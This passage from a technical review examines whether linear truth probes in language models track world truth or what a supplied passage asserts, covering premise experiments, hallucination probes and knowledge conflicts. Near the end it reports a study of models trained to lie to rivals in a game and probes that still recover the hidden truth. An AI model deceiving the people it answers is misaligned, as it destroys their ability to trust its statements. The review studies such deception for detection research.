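Schouten and colleagues trained one set of probes on prompts without premises and another on prompts with every premise affirmed, and tested both sets on new questions in all five conditions. They used logistic regression, the difference between the average activations for true and false statements, CCS and a variant of CCS called Contrast-Consistent Reflection (CCR). CCS tries to place the two answers of a pair at equal distances on opposite sides of a flat boundary. CCR requires more, namely that each activation be the mirror image of the other in that boundary. If w is a vector of length one perpendicular to the boundary, CCR minimises the average of

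‖x⁺ − (I − 2wwᵀ)x⁻‖

where I is the identity matrix and the matrix in brackets reflects x⁻ in the boundary. In a comparison of 30 random starting points on the smaller Llama, CCR settled on the same accuracy every time after 1,000 training steps, while CCS was still giving different ones.

### The premise effect and the error scores

The premise effect is the change in the probe's output when an affirmed premise precedes the hypothesis:

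PE = p(h; q⁺) − p(h)

It should be positive if the premise entails the hypothesis and negative if the premise contradicts it. Four error scores express other changes as multiples of the premise effect:

E1 = |p(h; q̃) − p(h)| / |PE|

E2 = |p(h; q′) − p(h)| / |PE|

E3 = max{[p(h; q⁻) − p(h)] / PE, 0}

E4 = |p(h; q⁻) − p(h; q⁺)| / |PE|

E1 and E2 should be zero, because neither random letters nor an unrelated sentence can change whether the hypothesis is true. A value of 1 means the irrelevant text changed the output as much as the real premise did.

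E3 tests for conditional belief, which is belief given that the text is true. Denying a supporting premise then either counts against the hypothesis or removes a reason to believe it, so the hypothesis's probability should be lower than it is with no premise, or stay the same. E3 is positive if the probability rises. E4 tests for marginal belief, under which the words "correct" and "incorrect" should not affect the probability, so E4 is positive whenever they do.

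A probe can't do well on both. Let r be the change after a denied premise as a multiple of the premise effect:

r = [p(h; q⁻) − p(h)] / PE

Then E3 = max{r, 0} and E4 = |1 − r|. The two scores add up to 1 when r is between 0 and 1, and to more than 1 otherwise. For example, suppose a probe gives "December" a probability of 0.60 with no premise and 0.90 after affirmed premises, so the premise effect is 0.30. The table shows what different outputs after denied premises would mean.

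| Output after denied premises | r | E3 | E4 | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.96 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 0.2 | wrong on either assumption |
| 0.90 | 1 | 1 | 0 | marginal belief |
| 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | between the two |
| 0.60 | 0 | 0 | 1 | conditional belief, if the denial only removes a reason |
| 0.30 | −1 | 0 | 2 | conditional belief, if the denial refutes the answer |

All four scores are undefined for a probe that reads prior belief, because its premise effect is zero. Schouten and colleagues therefore also report the average size of the premise effect, which they call premise sensitivity. The four scores are also the same for a probe and its mirror image, because mirroring reverses every change, including the premise effect. One CCS probe on EntailmentBank had the lowest errors of any layer for that method, but its accuracy was only 34% and it rated contradicted hypotheses higher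 than entailed ones. A separate score detects this reversal by counting premise effects in the wrong direction.

### Results on the science questions

The table shows each probe's average outputs for the smaller Llama on EntailmentBank, at the layer where that probe was most accurate. Here the right answer is the entailed hypothesis and the wrong answer is the contradicted one.

| Probe | Premises in training | Layer | Accuracy | Right answer, affirmed | Right answer, denied | No premise | Wrong answer, denied | Wrong answer, affirmed |
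|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | no | 16 | 93% | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.50 | 0.41 | 0.24 |
| Difference of averages | no | 19 | 89% | 0.71 | 0.54 | 0.49 | 0.46 | 0.31 |
| CCR | no | 14 | 63% | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.49 | 0.48 | 0.45 |
| Logistic regression | yes | 18 | 96% | 0.92 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Difference of averages | yes | 14 | 89% | 0.86 | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.16 |
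| CCR | yes | 16 | 87% | 0.86 | 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.18 |
| Model's own next-word probabilities | not applicable | – | 80% | 0.61 | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.38 |

The most informative row is the one for logistic regression trained without premises. Its training prompts contained only questions and answers, so its labels were world labels. When the test prompts included premises, the gap between its outputs for right and wrong answers was still much larger after affirmed premises (0.54) than after denied ones (0.18). A direction found using facts alone can therefore also carry information from the text.

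Word repetition by the model is unlikely to explain this result. If "incorrect" in the premises made "incorrect" more likely at the end, denial would lower the output for every hypothesis. Instead, it lowered the output for the right answer by 0.19 and raised it for the wrong one by 0.17.

The no-premise column is harder to interpret. Schouten and colleagues report one average per probe, in a column between those for entailed and contradicted hypotheses, and it presumably covers both. An average of 0.50 could then come from a probe that assigns 0.65 to right answers and 0.35 to wrong ones without a premise. In that case, the 0.59 after a denial would be a drop from 0.65, although the table seems to show a rise from 0.50.

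The error scores point the same way. If 0.50 were the no-premise value for right answers, the averages in the top row would give

E3 = (0.59 − 0.50) / (0.78 − 0.50) ≈ 0.32

E4 = (0.78 − 0.59) / (0.78 − 0.50) ≈ 0.68

but the published scores are 0.21 and 1.36. An average of ratios can differ from a ratio of averages, so the figures need not match. But the published scores add up to 1.57, well above 1, which means that on many questions the output after a denial was not between the no-premise and affirmed values. Since E3 is low, it was probably on the far side of the no-premise value in most of these cases. That is what conditional belief predicts when a denial counts against the answer.

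The following scores for the smaller Llama are again from each probe's most accurate layer.

| Dataset | Probe | Premises in training | E1 | E2 | E3 | E4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EntailmentBank | Logistic regression | no | 1.04 | 0.90 | 0.21 | 1.36 |
| EntailmentBank | Difference of averages | no | 0.68 | 0.79 | 0.20 | 1.28 |
| EntailmentBank | Logistic regression | yes | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.08 | 1.16 |
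| EntailmentBank | Difference of averages | yes | 0.51 | 0.61 | 0.04 | 1.26 |
| SNLI | Logistic regression | no | 0.91 | 1.13 | 0.89 | 1.13 |
| SNLI | Difference of averages | no | 0.91 | 1.06 | 1.03 | 0.54 |
| SNLI | Logistic regression | yes | 0.47 | 0.61 | 0.63 | 0.42 |
| SNLI | Difference of averages | yes | 0.46 | 0.57 | 0.68 | 0.35 |

On EntailmentBank, the accurate probes were much closer to conditional than to marginal belief. In the published tables for both sizes of Llama, every probe with an accuracy above 63% on this dataset has an E4 of at least 0.9. The probes that looked most like marginal belief were inaccurate. At layer 9 of the larger Llama, for example, a CCR probe trained without premises had an E4 of 0.25 but an accuracy of 58%. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) suggests that early layers can mislead in this way because directions found there may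 reflect surface features, such as whether a sentence contains a negation, rather than truth.

### Irrelevant premises

For logistic regression trained without premises, E1 is 1.04, so a string of random letters moved the output about as far, on average, as a relevant scientific fact did. The same kind of probe did worse on the larger Llama, with an E1 of 1.80. Part of this increase may be an artefact of the ratio, because the premise effect in the denominator is smaller when the model already encodes the answer. Training with affirmed premises lowered the smaller model's E1 to about 0.5, which is still large for meaningless text.

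The E2 scores on EntailmentBank are weaker evidence of a fault than they appear, because the unrelated premises there are distractors that Dalvi and colleagues supplied to make it harder to choose the relevant facts. "Clouds / dusts block visible light" has some bearing on why fog reduces visibility, so a sensible reader might adjust their judgment a little. The random letters and the captions from other pictures are irrelevant to the statements they precede.

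The effect of nonsense also weakens the case for conditional belief. E3 compares a prompt that has denied premises with a prompt that has none. If any extra text makes the probe less sure of the right answer, a denial will lower the output whatever it denies, and E3 will be zero even if the probe ignores what the premise says. E1 can't show whether this happened because it doesn't record the direction of the change. It would be better to compare the denied premise with a scrambled one also marked "incorrect". The dataset contains such prompts, but none of the error scores compares them. The contrast between affirmed and denied premises is safer evidence because those prompts differ only in the prefix "in-".

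Schouten and colleagues looked for a layer where a probe is accurate but premises have no effect. A probe there would measure the model's prior belief even when a text is present. They found no such layer, whether they trained the probe with or without premises. But random letters have an effect too, so some of the sensitivity at each layer may have nothing to do with what the premises say. In *How Context Shapes Truth*, Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma (2026) likewise found that in newer models with 3 to 12 billion parameters, truth directions with and without context become more alike in the middle layers but never coincide.

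### Photographs the model cannot see

SNLI tests only passage-relative labels, because whether "The children are wet" is true of the world depends on the photograph, which neither the model nor the workers who wrote the statements saw. Logistic regression trained on data that includes affirmed captions reaches 95% on this dataset by matching what the captions imply.

Without captions, the task makes little sense, because a statement such as "the men are at the restaurant eating" is neither true nor false of an unknown picture. Probes can still beat chance from accidental patterns in the workers' writing. *Investigating Biases in Textual Entailment Datasets* (2019) reports 64% accuracy at sorting SNLI statements without their captions. Such patterns may explain some odd results. Logistic regression trained without captions scored entailed statements 0.67 after an affirmed caption but 0.75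 after a denied one. These scores fit neither conditional nor marginal belief.

Probes trained with affirmed captions raise a different problem. Their E3 was at most 0.08 and their E4 at least 1.16 on EntailmentBank, while on SNLI their E3 was between 0.47 and 0.68 and their E4 between 0.35 and 0.60. These scores would mean that the model relied on its own estimate of the premise much more for SNLI's photographs than for EntailmentBank's science facts. But the model has strong grounds for judging science facts and none for judging a photograph it can't see. If E4 measured reliance on the model's own knowledge, the scores should show more reliance for the science facts.

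A more likely explanation is that the probes partly failed to account for the denial. All the captions in their training data were affirmed, so a probe would have been equally accurate whether it detected "this statement matches the caption" or "this statement is true given the caption". A probe that learned to detect a match would still detect one when the caption was called "incorrect". The outputs of logistic regression fit this explanation, with entailed statements getting 0.93 after an affirmed caption and 0.77 after a denied one. Some of the remaining confidence could be reasonable, since "Four children are playing in some water" would also be an incorrect caption for a picture of three wet children. Either way, a low E4 does not establish that a probe detects what the model believes independently of the text.

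### How far the denied premises create conflict items

EntailmentBank prompts with affirmed premises can't separate passage labels from world labels, because the premises are nearly all true, the right answer follows from them, and the wrong answer is false by both standards. An accuracy of 93% or 96% on these prompts is therefore an accuracy on both labels. A few questions are exceptions because they need a fact about an imagined scene, such as a ball rolling down a hill, and that fact has no world label.

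The denied premises look more promising, since the right answer stays true in the world while the text denies the reasons for it, but denying a reason doesn't always refute the conclusion. For example, one inference in EntailmentBank goes from a rule about species with similar characteristics to the conclusion that rhinoceroses and horses might share a common ancestor. They might share one even if the rule is wrong, so the conclusion's passage label is missing rather than false, and the item is not a conflict item. Schouten and colleagues allow for both possibilities in E3, which accepts any value at or below the no-premise value, but they do not sort the questions into the two kinds.

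Judging from the published sample prompts, many denials are stronger than this. All five EntailmentBank samples are conflict items, or nearly so. Four end with the right answer, and each of these denies at least one premise that nearly restates it. For example, one asks which measurement is best expressed in light-years. The answer is the distance between stars, and the prompt denies that the light-year is a measure of that distance. The fifth sample asks what happens to matter in a hot star and ends with the wrong answer, "gas". The prompt denies that heat of this kind forms plasma, and since plasma is the only other option, the text supports "gas".

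If the samples are typical, a probe that fully followed the text would score the right answer well under 0.5 after a denial. None of the accurate probes did so on average. Their average scores for the right answer were between 0.52 and 0.60 on the smaller Llama, and up to 0.67 on the larger one. The denials brought the scores for right and wrong answers much closer together, but right answers still scored higher.

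Several things could produce such an average. The probe might give nearly every right answer about 0.6, as it would if the model gave the text partial weight. It might instead track world truth on three-fifths of the questions, scoring right answers 0.92 as it does after affirmed premises, and track the text on the rest, scoring them 0.10. That mixture also averages about 0.6. Or the denials might refute fewer answers than the samples suggest. An experimenter could distinguish these cases by labelling whether each denied prompt refutes the answer or leaves it open, then reporting accuracy only on the refuted answers.

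### Base and instruction-tuned OLMo

Schouten and colleagues compared the two versions of OLMo-7B to test whether instruction tuning changes how much the text affects the output. They trained probes on EntailmentBank without premises and compared the ratio of E3 to E4 errors at each layer. In the later layers, the ratio shifted further towards E4 for the instruction-tuned version, so the output depended more on whether the prompt called a premise correct or incorrect. They take this to suggest that instruction tuning makes a model more likely to represent earlier assertions as true, even when they conflict with its own evaluation.

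That would be a problem for anyone who wants world labels from a chat model, since developers normally give such models this kind of training. But the same shift would appear if the tuned version were better at detecting the word "incorrect". The comparison also involves only one pair of models. Farquhar and colleagues' results seem to point in the opposite direction, because the instruction-tuned T5 model was less affected by Alice's opinion. The two results are compatible if instruction tuning trains a model to rely on what the prompt states directly but to give less weight to opinions the prompt attributes to a character.

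### Changing the premise inside the model

In another experiment, Schouten and colleagues changed the model's activations instead of the text. In layers 8 to 14 of the larger Llama, they shifted the activations at the end of each premise (the word "correct" or "incorrect" and the full stop after it) along the truth directions from their probes. The size of the shift was the distance between the averages for true and false statements. They then probed the hypothesis with the same directions.

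Moving affirmed premises towards "false" made entailed hypotheses less probable and contradicted ones more probable, as expected. The largest change was a fall of about ten percentage points for entailed hypotheses. Marking the premises "incorrect" in the text lowered the probability of the right answer by between 9 and 28 points on the same model, depending on the probe. The direction from logistic regression, which was the best classifier, had less effect than the other two directions, although the size of the push was the same.

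Schouten and colleagues conclude that the direction is one of the causal mediators of the inference from premise to hypothesis, meaning that the model's later processing uses the premise's position along it and the probe is not just detecting a by-product. The effect is modest, so the premise may also influence the hypothesis in other ways.

The experiment doesn't show whether this position represents world truth or passage-relative truth. An affirmed science premise is both true in the world and correct according to the prompt, so pushing it towards "false" could undo either. Measuring where a true premise lies along the direction when the prompt calls it incorrect would help distinguish the two. If it lies with the false statements, the position mainly reflects what the text asserts. If it lies with the true ones, the position mainly reflects what the model learned in training.

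### What the results imply about belief

Schouten and colleagues claim less about belief than their vocabulary might suggest. An earlier version of the paper calls the probes "belief probes", on the grounds that the activations resemble a kind of belief, while headings and captions in the conference version use "truth-value". They conclude that language models take context into account when they represent sentences as more or less likely to be true, and that context that should be irrelevant still has a sizeable effect. They acknowledge that it is hard to separate a model's beliefs, if it has any, from commonly held beliefs, and consider the results useful whoever the beliefs belong to.

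*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) cites them for the further doubt that truth probes may track coherence or likelihood instead of belief. This doubt applies to their own data. After two sentences about winter in New York, "December" is both the true answer and the more coherent one. After a denial of both sentences, it is still true but less coherent. A probe for coherence would therefore produce much the same pattern as a probe for conditional belief.

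*Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) measures conditional belief more directly, by training a probe on conditional statements. The training labels depend on whether each part of the conditional is true in fact. If the "if" part is true, or neither true nor false, the whole statement gets the label of the "then" part. If the "if" part is false, the label is "neither". "If Curie was born in Paris, she was born in France" would therefore be labeled neither true nor false, even though anyone born in Paris was born in France. Such a probe never learns to call a statement true because it follows from a false one, as a passage label requires when the passage is wrong.

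## Fact-trained probes and truth directions when a passage is added

Schouten and colleagues put a few short premises before each statement, but language models often answer from much longer texts, such as web pages from a search tool. Bao and colleagues trained probes on bare facts and tested them on questions about passages. Adarsh and colleagues measured how a passage changes the direction that separates true from false. Both studies labelled each item by only one standard, which limits what they can show about conflict items.

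### From single facts to passages

Bao and colleagues used training statements from six topics, such as "The salmon is a fish" and "The city of Krasnodar is in Russia". These statements had no accompanying passage, so their labels reflected world truth. The test items came from three datasets in which the model reads a text first.

| Dataset | Text | Item to judge | Source of the false items |
|---|---|---|---|
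| SciQ | science passage | answer to a multiple-choice question | a wrong option, picked at random |
| BoolQ | Wikipedia passage | "Yes" or "No" | the opposite answer |
| XSum | news article | short summary | summaries from a set annotated for hallucinations |

Some prompts also contained worked examples or a list of the possible answers. On Llama-3.1-8B, both additions generally made the probes more accurate. Bao and colleagues concluded that probes trained on facts generalise to questions about a passage and to summaries, but they give the scores only as charts. Results for Mistral-7B were less consistent, and its probes became less accurate on BoolQ when the prompt listed the possible answers.

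Bao and colleagues consider grounding in a context fundamentally different from factual correctness, because an answer that faithfully follows a false context is grounded but not factually correct. This matches the distinction between passage and world labels. In their appendix, however, they use "truthfulness" for agreement with either the context or world knowledge. They call agreement with world knowledge "factuality" and note that "contextual truthfulness" can include fiction, such as a maths problem set in an imaginary scenario.

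The distinction affects the scores only if some of the passages are false, and Bao and colleagues did not alter any. For example, one of their SciQ questions asks what we call compounds that can accept electrons. "Oxidants" is correct in chemistry, and a science passage will normally support that answer. BoolQ has very few conflict items, as explained earlier. A probe that ignored the passages completely could therefore do well on both datasets. The prompts for these two datasets always included the passages, so the results don't show how much the passages contributed.

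XSum is better evidence that the probes use the text. In one summary, the golfer Rory McIlroy is a shot behind the joint leaders after three rounds of the Turkish Airlines Open. A model with 8 billion parameters is unlikely to have memorized that in training, so a probe that classifies such summaries accurately probably relies on the article. But if the article is accurate, a summary that contradicts it is also false in the world, so the passage-relative and world-truth labels still agree.

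Some prompts contained false text, namely worked examples with wrong answers. On MMLU, a set of exam questions without passages, five examples, three of them wrong, had almost the same effect as five correct ones. Bao and colleagues infer that the probes judge the final answer and treat earlier answers as context. The wrong examples, like the absurd answers in Burns and colleagues' experiment, were about other questions and created no conflict items.

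An experimenter could edit SciQ passages to contradict the facts, for instance by changing one to say that compounds that accept electrons are "antioxidants". They could then score the fact-trained probe on the correct answer and the false one, before and after the edit.

### Probes trained to detect unsupported text

In *Do Androids Know They're Only Dreaming of Electric Sheep?*, CH-Wang, Van Durme and colleagues (2023) trained probes on labels that depend on the supplied text rather than on world truth. They had Llama-2-13B summarise news articles, reply in conversations using a sentence of background knowledge, and describe restaurants from lists of attributes. Three annotators marked the smallest parts of each response that would have to change for the source to support it. The probes predicted whether a response contained any such part.

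CH-Wang and colleagues call unsupported text a "hallucination" but note that it may be factually correct. In their example, the source says that a man called Deckard can now buy a Nubian goat. A summary that adds that the Nubian is a British breed counts as a hallucination, even if that is true. Their label differs slightly from the passage label because it groups statements that the text contradicts with statements that it doesn't address.

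The table gives F1 scores, which combine the share of hallucinated responses that a method flags with the share of flagged responses that are hallucinated. The last column gives the score for flagging responses at random, at the rate that yields the highest F1.

| Task | Best probe | Expert annotator | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| News summaries | 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.43 |
| Conversation | 0.94 | 0.89 | 0.79 |
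| Restaurant descriptions | 0.90 | 0.79 | 0.71 |

CH-Wang and colleagues also created real conflict items, though for a different purpose. For the conversation task, they used ChatGPT and manual editing to change the background sentence so that it no longer supported an existing reply. One reply calls Elvis one of the most famous musicians of the 20th century, but the altered sentence describes him as one of the least well-known. The reply is therefore true in the world but false according to the text.

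Half of the replies in this dataset had an altered source. The replies themselves were reference replies written to fit the original sentences, so most of them should be true in the world whether or not the source was altered. World truth would therefore be of little use for telling the two halves apart. A probe that flagged every reply would have a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 1, which gives

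F1 = 2 × 0.5 × 1 / (0.5 + 1) ≈ 0.67

Probes trained on altered sources reached an F1 of 0.95, and probes trained on the model's own errors reached 0.90. The second result is more informative because the sources in that training data were unedited, so the probe could not have learned to recognise signs of editing.

Some altered sources leave out the information in the reply rather than contradict it. But an F1 of 0.90 requires a recall of at least 0.9 / (2 − 0.9), or 82%. If half of the alterations were contradictions, the probe must have caught at least 64% of them, even if it caught every omission. So a probe trained with the right labels can usually recover what the text supports, even when the text conflicts with the facts. This result doesn't show whether a direction found from facts alone would give the same answers.

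These probes transferred poorly from one task to another. In news summarization, a probe trained on the model's own errors had an F1 of only 0.17 on summaries that people had edited to contain errors. CH-Wang and colleagues think the probes may have learned quirks of each dataset, but allow that there may be no consistent signal of hallucination.

This seems to conflict with the broad transfer that Bao and colleagues found, but the models differ. They also tested whether probes trained on affirmative statements work on negated ones. The probes succeeded on none of the six topics with Llama-2-7B, on four with Llama-2-13B and on all six with Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. A signal that is inconsistent in Llama 2 may therefore be more uniform in stronger models.

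Later work partly supports this. In *A Single Direction of Truth* (2025), linear probes on Gemma-2-9B reached an F1 of 0.98 on news summaries but only 0.70 on artificial contradictions. The score on contradictions rose to 0.84 with the 27-billion-parameter version. Contradictions may simply be harder to detect than additions, as CH-Wang and colleagues had also found. *Grounding Probes* (2026) reports AUROCs of 0.879 to 0.894 for probes on a model that reads an answer based on retrieved documents but did not write it. The probes were more accurate than the model's own replies when it was asked directly whether the answer was grounded.

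### How a passage changes the truth vector

Adarsh and colleagues compared truth directions instead of testing one probe in new settings. For each statement, they wrote four prompts telling the model to support or refute the statement, with or without a passage. Supporting a true statement or refuting a false one counts as a true completion, and the other two combinations count as false completions. They recorded the activation at the last token of the prompt, before the model began its answer.

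The truth vector of a statement is the activation for the true completion minus the activation for the false one. Let v be this vector without a passage and v′ the vector with one. Adarsh and colleagues calculated two quantities for each statement in every layer:

θ = arccos[ v′ · v / (‖v′‖ ‖v‖) ]

relative magnitude = ‖v′‖² / ‖v‖²

An angle θ of 0° means the two vectors point in the same direction, 90° means they are perpendicular, and 180° means they point in opposite directions. A relative magnitude above 1 means the passage moves the true and false activations further apart. The lengths are squared, so a value of 1.34, the highest final-layer average, means the distance increases by roughly 16%.

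The models were Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-Nemo-12B, Qwen3-4B and SmolLM3-3B, all trained to follow instructions. The eight datasets are subsets of four collections.

| Dataset | Statements | Passage |
|---|---|---|
| Borderlines | 982 | evidence on a geographical claim |
| Politifact | 907 | evidence on a political claim |
| ScienceFeedback | 618 | evidence on a scientific claim |
| MF2 | 1,736 | synopsis of a film |
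| Corporate Lobbying, bill | 500 | summary of a legal bill |
| Corporate Lobbying, company | 500 | description of a company |
| ConflictQA-Parametric | 1,244 | text that agrees with a model's memory |
| ConflictQA-Counter | 1,244 | text that contradicts a model's memory |

The angle between the vectors with and without a passage followed a similar pattern in all four models. It was close to 90 degrees in the early layers, then fell sharply to a minimum near layer 15 in Llama and Mistral and between layers 20 and 25 in the two smaller models. After that it stayed level or rose again, depending on the dataset. It never reached zero, which is consistent with Schouten and colleagues' results on layers.

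The angle was consistently larger for ConflictQA-Counter than for ConflictQA-Parametric. In Llama, Mistral and Qwen, it also rose again in the later layers for Counter. Adarsh and colleagues suggest that a passage that contradicts the model's memory continues to compete with it in those layers. They report how much more each passage turned the vector in the final layer than random letters of the same length did, so the gap between Counter and Parametric can be roughly estimated.

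| Model | Contradicting passage minus random letters | Agreeing passage minus random letters | Estimated gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 22.4° | 2.0° | about 20° |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 15.0° | 0.5° | about 14° |
| Qwen3-4B | 7.0° | −4.1° | about 11° |
| SmolLM3-3B | 2.3° | −3.1° | about 5° |

The estimate assumes that random letters rotate the vector by the same amount in both datasets. That may not be quite right, because the contradicting passages average 82 words and the agreeing ones 51, and the random texts match those lengths.

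The comparison has other limitations. The dataset's builders used GPT-4 to generate this part of ConflictQA, so the passages contradict GPT-4's memory, and Adarsh and colleagues acknowledge that their much smaller models may lack the same knowledge. They also kept only statements for which the model followed the instructions in all four prompts. With a passage present, Llama did so for 51% of the Counter prompts and 41% of the Parametric ones, so the two averages may cover different statements. A model's memory can also be wrong, in which case a passage that contradicts it may be right and the statement is not a conflict item.

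### What the angle cannot show

Let s be the activation when the prompt tells the model to support a statement, and r the activation when the prompt tells it to refute the statement. The truth vector is s − r if the statement is true and r − s if it is false. Changing the statement's label therefore reverses the vectors both with and without a passage, and the two minus signs cancel:

(−v′) · (−v) / (‖−v′‖ ‖−v‖) = v′ · v / (‖v′‖ ‖v‖)

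Reversing both vectors changes neither the angle between them nor their lengths, so their relative magnitude also stays the same. Adarsh and colleagues calculated the angle and relative magnitude for each statement before averaging, so assigning every label at random would produce exactly the same curves.

The labels were the same with and without the passage. If v′ instead used the passage label while v kept the world label, v′ would reverse on conflict items, so the cosine would change sign and an angle of t would become 180° − t. For example, suppose half the items in a dataset are conflict items, and that with world labels throughout, the angle averages 60° on these and 50° on the rest. The overall average is then 55°, but with passage labels for v′ it is (50° + 120°) / 2 = 85°. The activations are identical in both cases, so the angle cannot show which label the direction follows.

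The instructions in the prompts add a further problem. Part of the difference between s and r comes from telling the model to support rather than refute, whatever the statement. Call this part m, and let u be the part that depends on whether the statement is true. If y is 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, then

s − r = m + yu

and the truth vector, which is y(s − r), equals ym + u. If m is much longer than u, the angle mostly measures how the passage changes the effect of the instruction.

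Suppose m is three times as long as u and perpendicular to it, and the passage does not change m. If u followed world truth without a passage and passage truth with one, it would reverse on every conflict item. The cosine between the directions with and without the passage would be (9 − 1) / (9 + 1) = 0.8, an angle of about 37°. A complete switch from world truth to passage truth would therefore rotate the direction only moderately, and a passage that changed only m could produce the same angle. The larger angles for ConflictQA-Counter are compatible with such a switch, but they are equally compatible with a signal that marks the contradiction regardless of which side is true.

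Averaging the truth vectors before comparing them would help. If half of the statements are true, the ym terms cancel in the average and leave u. Adarsh and colleagues calculated averaged directions for another experiment, in which they shifted the model's activations along them to change its output. With passages present, this switched the output on every test statement in Llama, Mistral and SmolLM. In Qwen it switched the output on 11% to 100% of them, with the lowest figure on ConflictQA-Counter. An experimenter could test which label a direction matches better by taking the averaged direction from prompts without passages, applying it to conflict items with passages, and counting how often it matches each label.

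### Detecting the conflict itself

A probe can match the world label on a conflict item only if the activations still contain information about the fact after the model has processed the false passage. In *Analysing the Residual Stream of Language Models Under Knowledge Conflicts*, Zhao, Du and colleagues (2024) provide indirect evidence that they do. They asked Llama-3-8B questions without a passage and recorded its answers. They then repeated each question with a passage that either supported or contradicted the recorded answer, and trained logistic regression on last-token activations to distinguish the two kinds of prompt.

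Accuracy on questions that were not in the training data was at chance in the early layers, began to rise around layer 8 and peaked at about 90% around layer 14. Llama-2-7B showed a similar pattern on three datasets. The fuller follow-up, *Steering Knowledge Selection Behaviours in LLMs via SAE-Based Representation Engineering* (2024), also finds the signal in the middle layers and a decline in later ones.

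The label here is "conflict" or "no conflict", which is neither a passage label nor a world label. It depends on the model's own earlier answer, whether or not that answer was correct. If a probe detects a conflict for the statement "Curie was born in Paris", either the passage supports the statement and the model's memory does not, or the reverse. The signal is the same in both cases, so it can't show which of the two supports the statement.

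To detect a real contradiction, however, the model has to compare the passage with what it learned in training, so information from both must have been available somewhere in the model by about layer 14. But one or both may be missing from the last token, where truth probes are usually applied, or be in a form that a linear probe can't use. Alternatively, the classifier may have detected only that the passage was odd. A biography that puts Curie's birth in Tokyo contains an unlikely combination of words, and a model could detect this without using the fact that she was born in Warsaw.

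Using only the prompts with contradicting passages, Zhao and colleagues trained another probe to predict whether the model would answer from the passage or from memory. Its accuracy peaked around layers 16 and 17, slightly later than the conflict probe's. An answer from memory shows that the model still represents the remembered fact after reading the passage, but an answer from the passage doesn't show whether it does. *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models* (2026) cites 2025 research that traced knowledge from the passage and from memory through a model and found that the two coexist as superposed signals, with neither directly suppressing the other. If that is generally true, separate probes should be able to recover both passage-relative truth and world truth from the same input.

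### Training one probe for each label

A direct test would train one probe on passage labels and another on world labels, using the same inputs, then compare their directions and score each probe on the other's labels. No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have done this with passages that contradict known facts. *Context or Knowledge* (2026) has suitable material, although it studies whether models correctly report where their answers came from. For the question "What is the capital of France?", it has one document that gives Paris and another, with exactly the same number of tokens, that gives Tokyo.

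Training only on conflict items would be useless, because every passage label would be the opposite of the world label and the two probes would point 180° apart whatever the model represents. Training only on items where the labels agree would produce two identical probes. The share of conflict items therefore affects the angle between the probes even when the model stays the same.

A simple model makes the size of this effect clear. Suppose the activations contain passage truth along one direction and world truth along another, perpendicular to it and equally strong. Let c be the share of conflict items, and let half of the items be true by each label. The correlation between the labels is then ρ = 1 − 2c. If the experimenter finds each direction by subtracting the average activation for false items from the average for true ones, the cosine of the angle between the two results is

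2ρ / (1 + ρ²)

| Share of conflict items | Correlation between labels | Angle between the two directions |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 0° |
| 5% | 0.9 | 6° |
| 25% | 0.5 | 37° |
| 50% | 0 | 90° |
| 100% | −1 | 180° |

Only the row with 50% conflict items gives the true angle. With few conflict items, two completely separate representations would look almost identical. An even mixture also makes the cross-accuracies easy to interpret, since a perfect passage probe would score 50% on world labels.

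The angle between two probes is also an imperfect guide to how similarly they behave, because activations vary much more in some directions than in others. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) reports that Mahalanobis cosine similarity, which adjusts for this variation, predicts how well a truth probe from one domain works in another with an R² of at least 0.95.

The closest published experiment uses a game instead of passages. In *The Truth Was Never Gone*, Jayabahu (2026) gave models a secret value, 0 or 1, and a task that required them to tell the truth to an ally and lie to a rival. One label is the secret value and the other is the answer the task requires. The two labels always agree when the model talks to an ally and always differ when it talks to a rival, much as passage and world labels agree on accurate passages and differ on conflict items.

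Jayabahu trained a probe only on conversations with allies and tested it on conversations with rivals. In versions of Gemma-2-9B that had learned to lie to every rival, the probe's average AUROC was 0.006 for the secret value and therefore 0.994 for the required answer. A probe trained on both kinds of conversation, with the secret value as the label, reached 1.000 on the same activations. In four models trained by reward, the cosine between the two probes' directions in the final layer was between 0.53 and 0.59 (an angle of 54° to 58°).

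The mixed training set was about twice as large, so the improvement may not come entirely from separating the labels. The prompt also states the secret value, so the probe may be reading a copy of the input rather than anything learned in training. Still, the ambiguity also applies to passages, because a probe trained only on accurate passages could follow either label. Very low world accuracy on conflict items would not show that the model had lost the facts.

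Jayabahu also found that retraining a probe for each condition can create differences that do not appear with a fixed probe. With one version of the instructions to Llama-3.1-8B, a newly trained probe had an AUROC of 0.080 on rivals, while a probe carried over from another version scored 0.986 on the same conversations. Both were perfect on allies. Adarsh and colleagues calculated new truth vectors for each condition, so some of the change in direction they measured could likewise come from the recalculation, even if a direction found without passages still separates true from false when a passage is present.

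## Stories in which a character's belief differs from the narrated facts

Comparing two standards of truth on the same inputs requires texts for which the standards often give different labels, such as stories about mistaken characters. In *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others*, Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024) trained one set of probes on what a character believes and another on the narrated facts.

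### One story, two labels

The stories come from BigToM, a collection of short tests of theory of mind (the ability to work out what others believe, want or intend). In one story, a barista named Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk. While she is busy, a coworker replaces the oat milk with almond milk. The story ends with Noor either seeing the swap or missing it, and a statement about the pitcher follows.

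| Ending | Statement | True according to the narration | True according to Noor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noor sees the swap | The pitcher contains almond milk | yes | yes |
| Noor sees the swap | The pitcher contains oat milk | no | no |
| Noor misses the swap | The pitcher contains almond milk | yes | no |
| Noor misses the swap | The pitcher contains oat milk | no | yes |

Zhu and colleagues attribute the narration's label to an "oracle", a spectator who knows everything in the story. This label is the passage label with the narrator as the voice. Noor's label for a statement such as "The pitcher contains oat milk" is the passage label of the longer statement "Noor believes that the pitcher contains oat milk".

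### Probes on single attention heads

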